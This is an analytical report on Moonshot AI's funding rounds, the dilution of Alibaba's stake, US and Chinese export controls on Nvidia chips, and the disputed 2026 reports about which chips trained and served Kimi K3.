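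In December 2025 Moonshot raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. The investment firm IDG led the round, and Alibaba and Tencent joined it. By mid-February 2026 Moonshot was about to close another round, of more than $700 million. CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026) names Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital as joint leaders of this round, which came two years after Alibaba's first investment. Chen notes that the size of Alibaba's later investments is undisclosed.

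Headlines collected on DoNews' *月之暗面* page (Moonshot's Chinese name) describe a new $1 billion round in March 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) reports that Meituan's investment arm led a $2 billion round in May, which valued Moonshot at a little over $20 billion including the new money. The state-owned telecoms company China Mobile and the private equity firm CITIC also took part.

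iAfrica, citing the technology site TechCrunch, put the total raised in the six months to May at $3.9 billion. The December, February and May rounds add up to only $3.2 billion. The missing $700 million probably came from the financing reported in March, which may have closed at less than its $1 billion target.

Reports also disagree about when the May round closed. iAfrica treated it as complete in May, based on a post by the advisory firm Huafeng Capital, but a month later Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) described it as about to close. The discrepancy is small, since investors often agree on a price weeks before they all sign and pay.

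Moonshot started its next round before the Meituan round closed. In June it sought up to $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, which TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) identifies as pre-money. On 23 July, a week after the release of K3, Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, put the valuation at just over $30 billion. *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (Lv, 2026) reports that it had reached $35 billion by the end of the month and that investors had put in more than $3.5 billion.

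These figures can all be right. Wallstreetcn's *Excess Financing of $3.5 Billion* (2026) gives $35 billion as the post-money valuation. Subtracting the $3.5 billion of new investment leaves $31.5 billion, which matches Gordon's "just over $30 billion". The lead investor is less certain. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, says China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund anchored the round, while Lv names no lead investor.

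A valuation of $35 billion was more than a hundred times Moonshot's annualized revenue, which Sacra puts at $300 million in June 2026. A large cluster would have absorbed much of that income, so Moonshot still needed investors' money to pay for compute.

### How much Alibaba still owns

In July 2026, news articles and investment sites still gave Alibaba's stake as 36%. Webull's *AI Startup Moonshot Just Launched Its Record-Setting Kimi K3 Model*, for example, used the present tense for the figure and recommended Alibaba shares partly because of it. Chen gave the same figure but correctly traced it to the fiscal 2024 filings. The figure is probably too high now, because each funding round creates new shares.

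In July 2026, Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, including the new money. The buyers received 10% of the company, so everyone else's percentage shrank by a tenth. A shareholder with 20% that bought nothing would have ended with 18%. To keep 20%, it would have had to buy 20% of the new shares for $700 million.

The table applies this calculation to every round since 2024. The first results column assumes Alibaba bought no more shares. The second assumes that it bought enough to keep its percentage in December 2025 and February 2026, the two later rounds in which reports name it as an investor. These percentages are calculations, and neither company has disclosed them.

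| Round and lead investors | Raised | Valuation after the round | Alibaba's share if it bought no more | Alibaba's share if it kept pace in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024: Alibaba, Monolith | $1bn | $2.5bn | 36% (disclosed) | 36% (disclosed) |
| August 2024 | $0.3bn | $3.3bn | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| December 2025: IDG | $0.5bn | $4.3bn | 28.9% | 32.7% |
| February 2026: Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital | $0.7bn | $10bn | 26.9% | 32.7% |
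| Spring 2026 (inferred) | $0.7bn | $18bn (assumed) | 25.9% | 31.5% |
| May 2026: Meituan | $2bn | $20bn | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| July 2026: state AI fund, according to Park | $3.5bn | $35bn | 20.9% | 25.5% |

On these assumptions, Alibaba owned between about 21% and 25% of Moonshot at the end of July 2026. Maintaining its percentage stake through the two rounds would have cost about $390 million. Keeping the full 36% would have required investing about $2.8 billion across all the later rounds or buying shares from other holders. A company of Alibaba's size could do that, but Alibaba does not appear as an investor in the accounts of the May and July rounds.

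The range changes little with the less certain inputs. Treating the valuations from August 2024 to spring 2026 as pre-money would add about 0.6 of a percentage point to the lower figure. Valuing the inferred spring round at $12 billion, the top of the range reported in February, would subtract about 0.4. Undisclosed share transactions could matter more. Alibaba may have bought more than its proportional part of the February round, which it helped to lead, or it may have sold shares. Moonshot may also have issued new shares to its staff, which would reduce Alibaba's stake by about one percentage point for every 5% of the company issued.

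At the July price, 21% to 25% of Moonshot was worth roughly $7 billion to $9 billion on paper. If Alibaba bought nothing after 2024, its stake would have been diluted, but its shares were still worth about nine times what it had paid. Moonshot's valuation rose about fourteenfold over the same period, but part of that increase was the cash that new investors put in.

Chinese company records do not yet establish the size of Alibaba's stake. In July 2026 several state-linked funds became shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company, according to Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). One of them, a Shenzhen fund whose largest backer is China's national social security fund, held 11.76%, according to Sina's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿，月之暗面90后创始人4次登上《新闻联播》* (2026). The same article lists Alibaba and Tencent as investors but does not give their percentages.

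The 11.76% looks too high to be a share of the whole business, because a fund that bought the entire December 2025 round would have received 11.6%, and later rounds would have reduced that. A possible explanation, based on Sacra's account, is that investors have been moving their holdings into the Chinese company, and those who moved early temporarily appear to own more than they do. The records were still changing in September, when the company's registered capital, the nominal sum on which these percentages are based, rose fivefold, according to Sina's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026). A Hong Kong prospectus would have to name Moonshot's largest shareholders and their stakes.

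Alibaba could keep its influence with a smaller percentage, because vetoes and board seats often belong to a named investor or a class of shares and can survive several rounds of dilution. But Moonshot clearly needs Alibaba's money less than it did. Alibaba supplied about 80% of the February 2024 round. If it only kept pace in two of the later rounds, it supplied about 5% of the $7.4 billion that Moonshot raised between December 2025 and July 2026. By then Moonshot could raise money from many other investors, but very few of them could also rent it thousands of Nvidia chips.

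## Why Chinese AI developers came to rent their Nvidia chips, 2022 to mid-2026

In October 2022, a few months before Yang founded Moonshot, the United States began requiring a licence to export the fastest AI chips to China. It has revised the rules several times since, each time changing which Hopper chips Nvidia could sell there. Large cloud companies could afford to stock up whenever sales were allowed. Moonshot had little money until February 2024, and by then Nvidia could no longer sell China the H800, the best Hopper chip it had been able to sell there without a licence.

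### The US rules on Hopper chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. On 16-bit numbers, an H100, H200 or H800 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16) and an H20 scores 2,368 (148 × 16).

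The 2022 rule covered chips that had both a processing-performance score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 GB/s or more. The H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia then released the H800, which needed no licence because its links ran at only 400 GB/s.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed, which ended sales of the H800. It also set a lower limit of 2,400 for chips of Hopper's size, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below it. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new rule kept the China-wide licensing of 2022 and added a worldwide requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered. BIS said the two sets of rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones that matter most for military use.

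From early 2024 Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence. In April 2025 the US government began requiring one because of the chip's fast memory and links, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of H20 revenue from China in return.

President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the US government received a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is within both limits, but the B300's score of at least 36,000 is too high. Jeffrey Kessler, who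 heads BIS, argued in its announcement that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

The licences come with many conditions. For any chip model, such as the H200, the total computing power sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from every shipment, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China. The government probably collects its fee when they enter, since Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US tariffs rose in parallel on chips in the same performance range.

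One license condition requires the exporter to give BIS a list of the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. If Alibaba bought licensed H200s to rent to Moonshot, the US government should have a list that includes Moonshot.

Another condition could cause problems for Moonshot, which lets anyone download its models' parameters. Unless BIS agrees, cloud companies and their customers may not transfer the parameters of a model trained on the licensed chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. The rule does not mention open-weight models, and BIS may not regard publication as a transfer, but a cautious developer would ask BIS before training an open-weight model on licensed H200s.

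### Chinese companies' data centres abroad

The January 2026 rule did not help Chinese companies that wanted H200s for data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS still presumed that it would refuse licences for those sales, though some exporters were unsure whether they needed one.

The confusion began with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule moved the 2023 headquarters requirement to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*), which left it unclear whether the headquarters requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that exporters have needed a licence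 since 17 November 2023 to supply such items to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever its data centre is.

A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified existing requirements. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, blamed BIS for failing to enforce them. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a claim that Chinese companies had obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through such subsidiaries. No official count exists, so the number could be well off. The guidance left those chips running, because BIS told genuine data-centre operators they could keep using their equipment until further notice.

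### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

China's government has its own reasons to restrict Nvidia's sales. It wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which need customers in order to improve their products. It also worries about relying on a supplier that the US government can cut off at any time.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States had promised H20 licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that outsiders could control the chip. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, according to Bloomberg, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres would have to use domestic chips. Nvidia sold only about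 $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, although it had permission to sell them.

The H200 met similar resistance at first. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let it in. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, mostly for three large internet companies, and that other buyers had to wait for later approvals.

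Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At $30,000 to $35,000 each, that would be roughly 70,000 to 80,000 H200s. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

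Beijing has objected to American restrictions while imposing its own. In July 2026 it denounced a move in Congress to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, calling such curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The two positions are compatible because Beijing would like to decide for itself how many Nvidia chips enter the country and which companies get them.

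### Why the large cloud companies came out ahead

All of this favoured companies that could buy quickly and in bulk. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. Moonshot, then a few months old, was worth a small fraction of that and could hardly have built up a stock of H800s before sales ended in October.

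Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese customers also ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information, before the licence requirement arrived in April. A cloud company can take the risk of buying early because it can use the chips for its own models and for thousands of other customers. A start-up that spends most of its money on chips may have to sell them at a loss if its next model fails.

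Licensing also gave established cloud companies an advantage. A buyer of H200s has to show that it has secure buildings and procedures for screening remote users, which these companies already have. It also needs Beijing's approval, and Beijing put the internet companies first. A start-up could in principle apply to both governments, but renting from a company that has already gone through the process is much simpler.

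Large companies could also train models abroad. Alibaba runs data centres in several South-East Asian countries, and the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region, typically in data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. A start-up can rent abroad too, but it has to find a supplier, move its data and accept that the US government may change the rules during a training run.

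Alibaba's advantage over other suppliers in China therefore came partly from timing. It had the cash to buy Hopper chips while it could do so lawfully, and export controls then made those chips hard to replace. This raised the value of the cloud credits it gave Moonshot in 2024. The controls thus strengthened China's largest technology companies relative to its start-ups.

### Which chips were lawful in 2026

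"Restricted chips" can mean chips with very different legal statuses. The table covers only US law as of mid-2026.

| How a Chinese company got the compute | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| It bought the chips before a rule restricted them, such as H800s delivered by October 2023 | It may keep, use and rent them out; handing the chips themselves to another Chinese company generally takes a licence |
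| It bought the chips under a licence, such as H20s or H200s | Lawful if everyone keeps to the conditions of the licence |
| It rented chips in a third country | Generally lawful if the owner acquired the chips lawfully |
| It obtained chips that someone had brought into China without the necessary licence | A breach by the exporter, and also by anyone who buys or uses them knowing how they arrived |

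Identical chips can therefore differ in legal status depending on when and how they arrived, and nobody can tell from a Kimi model which kind trained it. The legal position of a customer who rents time on smuggled chips is less clear than that of a buyer. The rules forbid knowingly "using" such chips, but it is debatable whether renting them remotely counts as use, and a customer often cannot check where its supplier's chips came from.

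Smugglers usually hide the final user by sending chips to an intermediary in a country that faces fewer restrictions and misstating where the chips will go next. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated the company Megaspeed on suspicion of this kind of smuggling. The US government has also made allegations about Moonshot's chips, but the reported Alibaba agreement does not by itself imply a breach of export controls, because Alibaba could have bought large numbers of Hopper chips legally.

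### Renting restricted chips abroad

US export law developed around physical goods and software that cross a border. When a Chinese engineer logs in to a server in Malaysia, the engineer receives results but the chips stay there. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the official position to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS found that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated this in 2014.

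Another law firm, Freshfields, described the law in similar terms on 30 July 2026, the day before the Bloomberg story. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that US controls did not generally stop data centres from renting chips to customers in countries that could not import them. It adds that the business still carried risks, because giving a customer remote access to controlled technology, such as technical designs, can count as an export, and Americans who help with certain activities may need a licence themselves.

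People who wanted to stop the rentals disagreed about whether BIS already had the power to do so. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) said BIS had none. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, argues only that the controls "do not clearly reach" rented compute.

The bill in that title would settle the matter by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Senator McCormick's office (2025) gave the example of a Chinese company renting a cluster in an overseas data centre. The Commerce Department could require a licence for this if it saw a risk to national security. By the end of July the Senate had not voted on its version, which IAPS thought defined cloud services too narrowly.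 In June, two House members proposed a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) by the news agency IANS.

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, the administration released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It regulates the chips rather than their rental, which leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February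 2027, to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s reach that total, and 20,000 would score about 26 times the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips across several sites if it runs those sites as one linked system. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips abroad for small experiments, but not enough to train a model like K3.

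The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. This helps Alibaba and ByteDance, which run large shopping and video services, but not Moonshot. Unless the recipient belongs to an American company, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and Indonesia, the location of Moonshot's abandoned deal.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and a data centre that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a respectable defence. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against existing data centres that do not get a licence, which may mean it doubts that it could punish them for chips they already have. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", which, read literally, might include Alibaba's own buildings in China, although American officials would have great difficulty inspecting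 them. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

People who think the controls worked can cite Chinese developers. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's engineers attributed the modest size of their cluster to regulatory constraints. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American developers could devote far more of theirs to research. Moonshot also had to stop taking new subscribers after K3's launch.

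Some of these claims may be self-serving, since a founder can blame a chip shortage instead of his own decisions. But Lin worked for one of the best-supplied companies in China, and a company is unlikely to give up revenue by turning away paying customers just to make a political point. The evidence that Chinese developers were short of compute is good, but it is harder to say how much better their models would have been with more.

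People who think the controls failed fall into two groups that want opposite things. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang had a commercial interest in the matter, but Chinese chipmakers, including Alibaba's T-Head, have grown quickly. Beijing was promoting domestic chips well before 2022, however, so the controls explain only part of that growth.

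The other group thinks the controls left gaps. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Many lawmakers share this view and want Congress to review licences and the government to track chips after sale (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Their best evidence is that Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as the H100 until October 2023, and for three years after that could legally rent the H100 itself in another country.

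K3 came close to a leading American model in the fourth year of the controls, so both groups of critics would probably cite it. But if Moonshot trained it on H800s that Alibaba had bought before October 2023, no later enforcement could have prevented that. If Moonshot rented chips abroad, the November rule might have stopped it. If it used smuggled chips, the rules were already strict enough and the problem was enforcement.

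## What Bloomberg reported, Alibaba denied and Washington alleged, July and August 2026

In the second half of July 2026, a White House official, The Information and Bloomberg each gave an account of where Moonshot gets its chips. Only Bloomberg's involves Alibaba. The accounts differ on the chips' generation, which country they are in, and whether Moonshot bought or rented them, but they conflict less than they first appear to.

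### From K3's launch to the Bloomberg report

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July and planned to release its parameters on 27 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). Nobody else could run the model in the meantime, so all the demand for it fell on Moonshot's own compute. Yutong Zhang, the company's president, said that annualized revenue rose more on 17 July than on any earlier day, according to TMTPost's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？*

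On Sunday 19 July Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. It said in a notice that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were close to the limit of its cluster. It would keep its current compute for existing subscribers and reopen subscriptions in stages as new compute arrived. It also planned to sell its coding tool separately from the main subscription, to match compute to demand more closely. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) gives the same reason for the pause.

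Moonshot was short of compute for answering users, a separate problem from a shortage for training. It had run into this before K3. In April, Kimi and its rivals MiniMax and Zhipu all had overloaded or interrupted services, according to TMTPost, citing Caixin. Zhipu had already cut daily sales of its coding plan to a fifth of their usual level in January.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. A GB300 combines Blackwell chips of the B300 type with an Nvidia-designed CPU. According to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing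 from Anthropic*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had copied the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3, but presented no evidence of this.

The two chip allegations differ in seriousness. Anyone who sold GB300 servers to Moonshot needed a licence, whereas using GB300s in Thailand could have been an ordinary rental, which US rules generally allowed in July. Kratsios was also less sure what the chips were for, writing "likely". In the words Stan quotes, he named no seller, date or number of chips. The US government may have better evidence than he gave, because it can draw on customs records and intelligence, but outsiders cannot check this.

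Nvidia's only reported reaction was its chief executive's argument that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. That argument does not settle whether Moonshot had GB300s.

*Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) cited a separate report by The Information on the morning of 29 July in Taipei, so that report was published no later than 28 July, American time. Three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Two people described early plans for a significantly larger successor, Kimi K4. Moonshot was looking for more Blackwells to train it.

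According to the report, as described in Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot used Blackwell servers in the data centres of two Chinese companies. Neither company had enough of them, so Moonshot's engineers had to link eight-chip servers in different data centres. Moonshot relied on H20s to answer users' questions. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training leading models on Chinese chips was difficult or impossible, and that buyers had to wait months for the chips. Tom's Hardware adds that the US Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Chinese companies had access to chips such as Blackwells.

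The Information presented its findings as confirming part of Kratsios's post. They support him on the use of Blackwells, but not on the claim that Moonshot "acquired" servers, because the servers in this account belonged to other companies. The servers were also probably in China, since Tom's Hardware says they got past Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. The equipment may have been different too, since Nvidia sells GB300s mainly in cabinets of 72 linked chips, while an eight-chip server normally holds B200s or B300s.

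Bloomberg published its story about Alibaba on Friday 31 July (The Next Web dates it to Thursday, possibly because of time zones). Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 7% in early trading on Monday 3 August, and Sina's *据报月之暗面与阿里达成2万张英伟达芯片协议 阿里巴巴-W早盘涨超7%* (2026) linked the rise to the story. The same article values Alibaba's stake in Moonshot at about $5 billion, or 15% of the company. It gives no source for the 15%, which is well below the 21% to 25% calculated above from the funding rounds. Its claim that Alibaba invested in every later round while spending only $800 million in total is also hard to reconcile with Alibaba's annual report.

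### The claims in Bloomberg's report

The summaries by Rooprai, The Next Web and the newsletter Asia Tech Review (*Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*) agree on most of what Bloomberg reported. The table shows who made each claim and who responded.

| Claim | Bloomberg's source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips | People familiar with the matter | Alibaba did not deny it, according to The Next Web; it confirmed renting Moonshot some Nvidia capacity, according to Asia Tech Review |
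| The chips belong to the Hopper generation | Unnamed people | Alibaba declined to say which chips they were |
| They are H200s | Several people close to Moonshot | Alibaba denied it |
| They provide a key part of the computing power behind Kimi | Unnamed people | None reported |
| Alibaba expects companies it invests in to use its cloud | Unnamed people | None reported |
| Moonshot can get Blackwells through South-East Asia | One person familiar with Moonshot's procurement | None reported, but Kratsios had already alleged that it used GB300s in Thailand |

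Reuters could not reach Moonshot for comment outside business hours. The White House, the Commerce Department and Nvidia did not immediately respond to Rooprai.

The best supported of these claims is that some kind of rental exists. If Asia Tech Review is right, Alibaba itself confirmed it, and the evidence no longer comes only from unnamed people. But the newsletter's account of that confirmation deserves some caution, because it goes further than Reuters or The Next Web, and the newsletter makes at least one mistake elsewhere. It presents Kratsios's allegation as a rival theory about the chips Alibaba supplied, when Kratsios was talking about servers that Moonshot had acquired and others in Thailand.

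Even an outright confirmation of "some Nvidia capacity" would not confirm the number of chips, which comes only from Bloomberg's sources. "About 20,000" could be the number already running, the most Moonshot may use at one time, or the total Alibaba has promised to provide eventually. The difference matters a good deal to Moonshot, which was turning customers away in July.

Bloomberg's sources were also vague about how much Moonshot depends on these chips. Rooprai writes "key portion", The Next Web writes "substantial portion", and Sina uses a phrase that means roughly "a considerable part". None of the three gives a percentage, so the chips might provide a quarter of Moonshot's compute or most of it.

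Alibaba's expectation that start-ups in its portfolio will use its cloud is consistent with its first investment in Moonshot, which included credits that Moonshot could spend only on Alibaba's cloud. But an expectation is weaker than an obligation, and if the reports about Blackwells are even partly right, Moonshot apparently remained free to use other suppliers.

Only one person described the route to Blackwells in South-East Asia, and that person did not say whether Moonshot rented or bought the chips. This is thin evidence by itself, but Kratsios had named Thailand nine days earlier, and the Indonesian deal that Moonshot abandoned in November was also for Blackwells, according to The Information. Together, these accounts make it quite likely that Moonshot was at least trying to get Blackwells in the region, though they don't show how many it obtained.

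### What Alibaba denied

Alibaba's spokesperson told Reuters, "The alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us is completely groundless." This statement denies only the supply of one model of chip. Denying that there was any agreement would have been the natural way to deny the whole story.

Alibaba could have had innocent reasons for answering narrowly. Cloud companies rarely discuss their customers' contracts, and the H200 was the one detail that could have caused Alibaba legal trouble. Moonshot had publicly released K3's parameters a few days earlier, so if it had trained K3 on licensed H200s from Alibaba, US officials might have asked both companies whether they had broken the licence's limits on transferring parameters.

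This gave Alibaba a strong reason to deny supplying H200s whether or not it had. But Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and a plainly false statement about a story that moves its share price could get it sued. The denial is therefore probably literally true, but it would be unwise to infer more from it.

Read literally, it is compatible with several arrangements:

| What Alibaba might be renting out | Fits Alibaba's statement? | Fits the people who named the H200? | Other evidence |
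|---|---|---|---|
| Its own H800s, bought by October 2023 | Yes | No | Moonshot trained earlier Kimi models on H800s |
| Its own H20s | Yes | No | Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot uses H20s to answer users |
| H200s that another company owns abroad | Only on a narrow reading | Yes | Chinese cloud companies have re-let foreign-owned chips before |
| Its own H200s | No | Yes | Beijing approved the first licensed purchases in late January 2026 |

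The case for H800s is that Moonshot used them for K2.5 and, according to InfoQ (2025), for K2. No source names the owner of those chips, though Alibaba is an obvious guess.

However, several people close to Moonshot told Bloomberg that the chips were H200s. If they were engineers, they are unlikely to have been mistaken, since anyone who can log in to a server can display the name of its chips with one command. Investors or salespeople could more easily have confused an H800 with an H200. People close to Moonshot also had some reason to say the chips were H200s just after Kratsios's post, because Chinese companies could buy H200s under licence but could not buy Blackwells. But Bloomberg's report also described a channel for getting Blackwells, which Moonshot is unlikely to have wanted published.

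Only one arrangement in the table would make both Alibaba and these people right. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes gained access to restricted chips that foreign companies own overseas, then rented that capacity to customers in China. If Alibaba rented such capacity to Moonshot, its spokesperson could have meant that another company supplied the H200s. That would require a very narrow reading of "from us", and Alibaba has not suggested it.

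#### Location, start date and price

We could partly infer the chips' location from their type. A cluster of H800s or H20s, the China-market models, is probably in China. Twenty thousand H200s are more likely to be abroad, at least if Moonshot has used them for long. If they are abroad, the US rule of November 2026 would require the data centre to have a licence by February 2027 to keep providing so much compute to a Chinese company.

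The start date would also show whether Moonshot could have trained K3 on the chips. Beijing approved the first licensed H200s less than six months before K3's launch. Nvidia then had to send samples through an American laboratory and ship the chips, and Alibaba had to install them, before training could begin. That timetable is tight but possible. It would be much easier to meet with H800s that Alibaba had owned since 2023.

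The subscription pause doesn't make clear whether Alibaba's chips were already running on 19 July. If they were, Moonshot ran short of compute despite having them. But Moonshot said in its notice that new compute was on its way, which could have included some or all of Alibaba's 20,000 chips. Chips that arrived after the launch would have helped Moonshot serve K3 but could not have helped train it.

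The price is also unknown. Running 20,000 chips for a year takes about 175 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $350 million, more than Moonshot's annualized revenue of $300 million in June. At $1, it would cost half as much. Moonshot may also have paid partly with its cloud credits from 2024. If those were worth about $390 million, they would cover the whole cluster for about 13 months at $2 per chip-hour, so Moonshot could have used them up well before K3 if the arrangement began early.

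It is also unclear whether Alibaba has reserved these chips for Moonshot alone. Under an exclusive reservation, Moonshot would pay for all 20,000 chips even when some were idle, and Alibaba could not take them back for Qwen during a training run. If Moonshot shares the chips with other customers, it would probably pay less but might have to wait for them. In that case 20,000 is an upper limit, and Moonshot could get much less compute.

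### Whether Moonshot trained K3 on Alibaba's chips

Asia Tech Review and The Next Web say Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Alibaba chips. Rooprai and Sina say only that Alibaba supplies part of Moonshot's compute.

The weaker version is probably closer to what Bloomberg's sources knew. Rooprai's summary mentions K3 and its size, and separately describes the agreement with Alibaba. If Bloomberg had reported that Moonshot trained the world's largest open-weight model on these chips, that would have been the most important fact in the story, and a news agency would be unlikely to leave it out. The stronger version could have arisen because K3 was the Kimi model in the news that week.

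"The computing power behind the Kimi models" covers several kinds of work. Moonshot had released K2, K2.5 and K2.6 before K3 and may have used Alibaba's chips to train any of them. It also has to run many small experiments before choosing a design for a large model. By mid-July, it was using almost all the capacity it had for answering users.

The report did not establish that Moonshot used all 20,000 Hoppers to train K3, so K3's training cost can't be worked out from that number. Such a calculation can only show what a cluster of this size could have done.

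### How the Hopper and Blackwell accounts could both be true

The Information reported that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips "including" Blackwells, so it may have used other Nvidia chips too. In Rooprai's summary of the Bloomberg story, the 20,000 Hoppers are also separate from the Blackwells in South-East Asia. A company short of compute will take chips from wherever it can get them, and Moonshot could have used both generations.

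Moonshot could have divided the work by stage, using Alibaba's Hoppers for the first stage and scattered Blackwell servers for the later one. In the first stage, a developer trains a model to predict text, in one long run that needs a fast network. Later, it usually has the model attempt large numbers of problems and trains it on the attempts that succeed. The chips spend much of this later stage generating answers, which separate groups of chips can do, just as they can when serving users. Slow links between buildings therefore do less harm in this stage, which would explain how servers in different data centres were useful to Moonshot.

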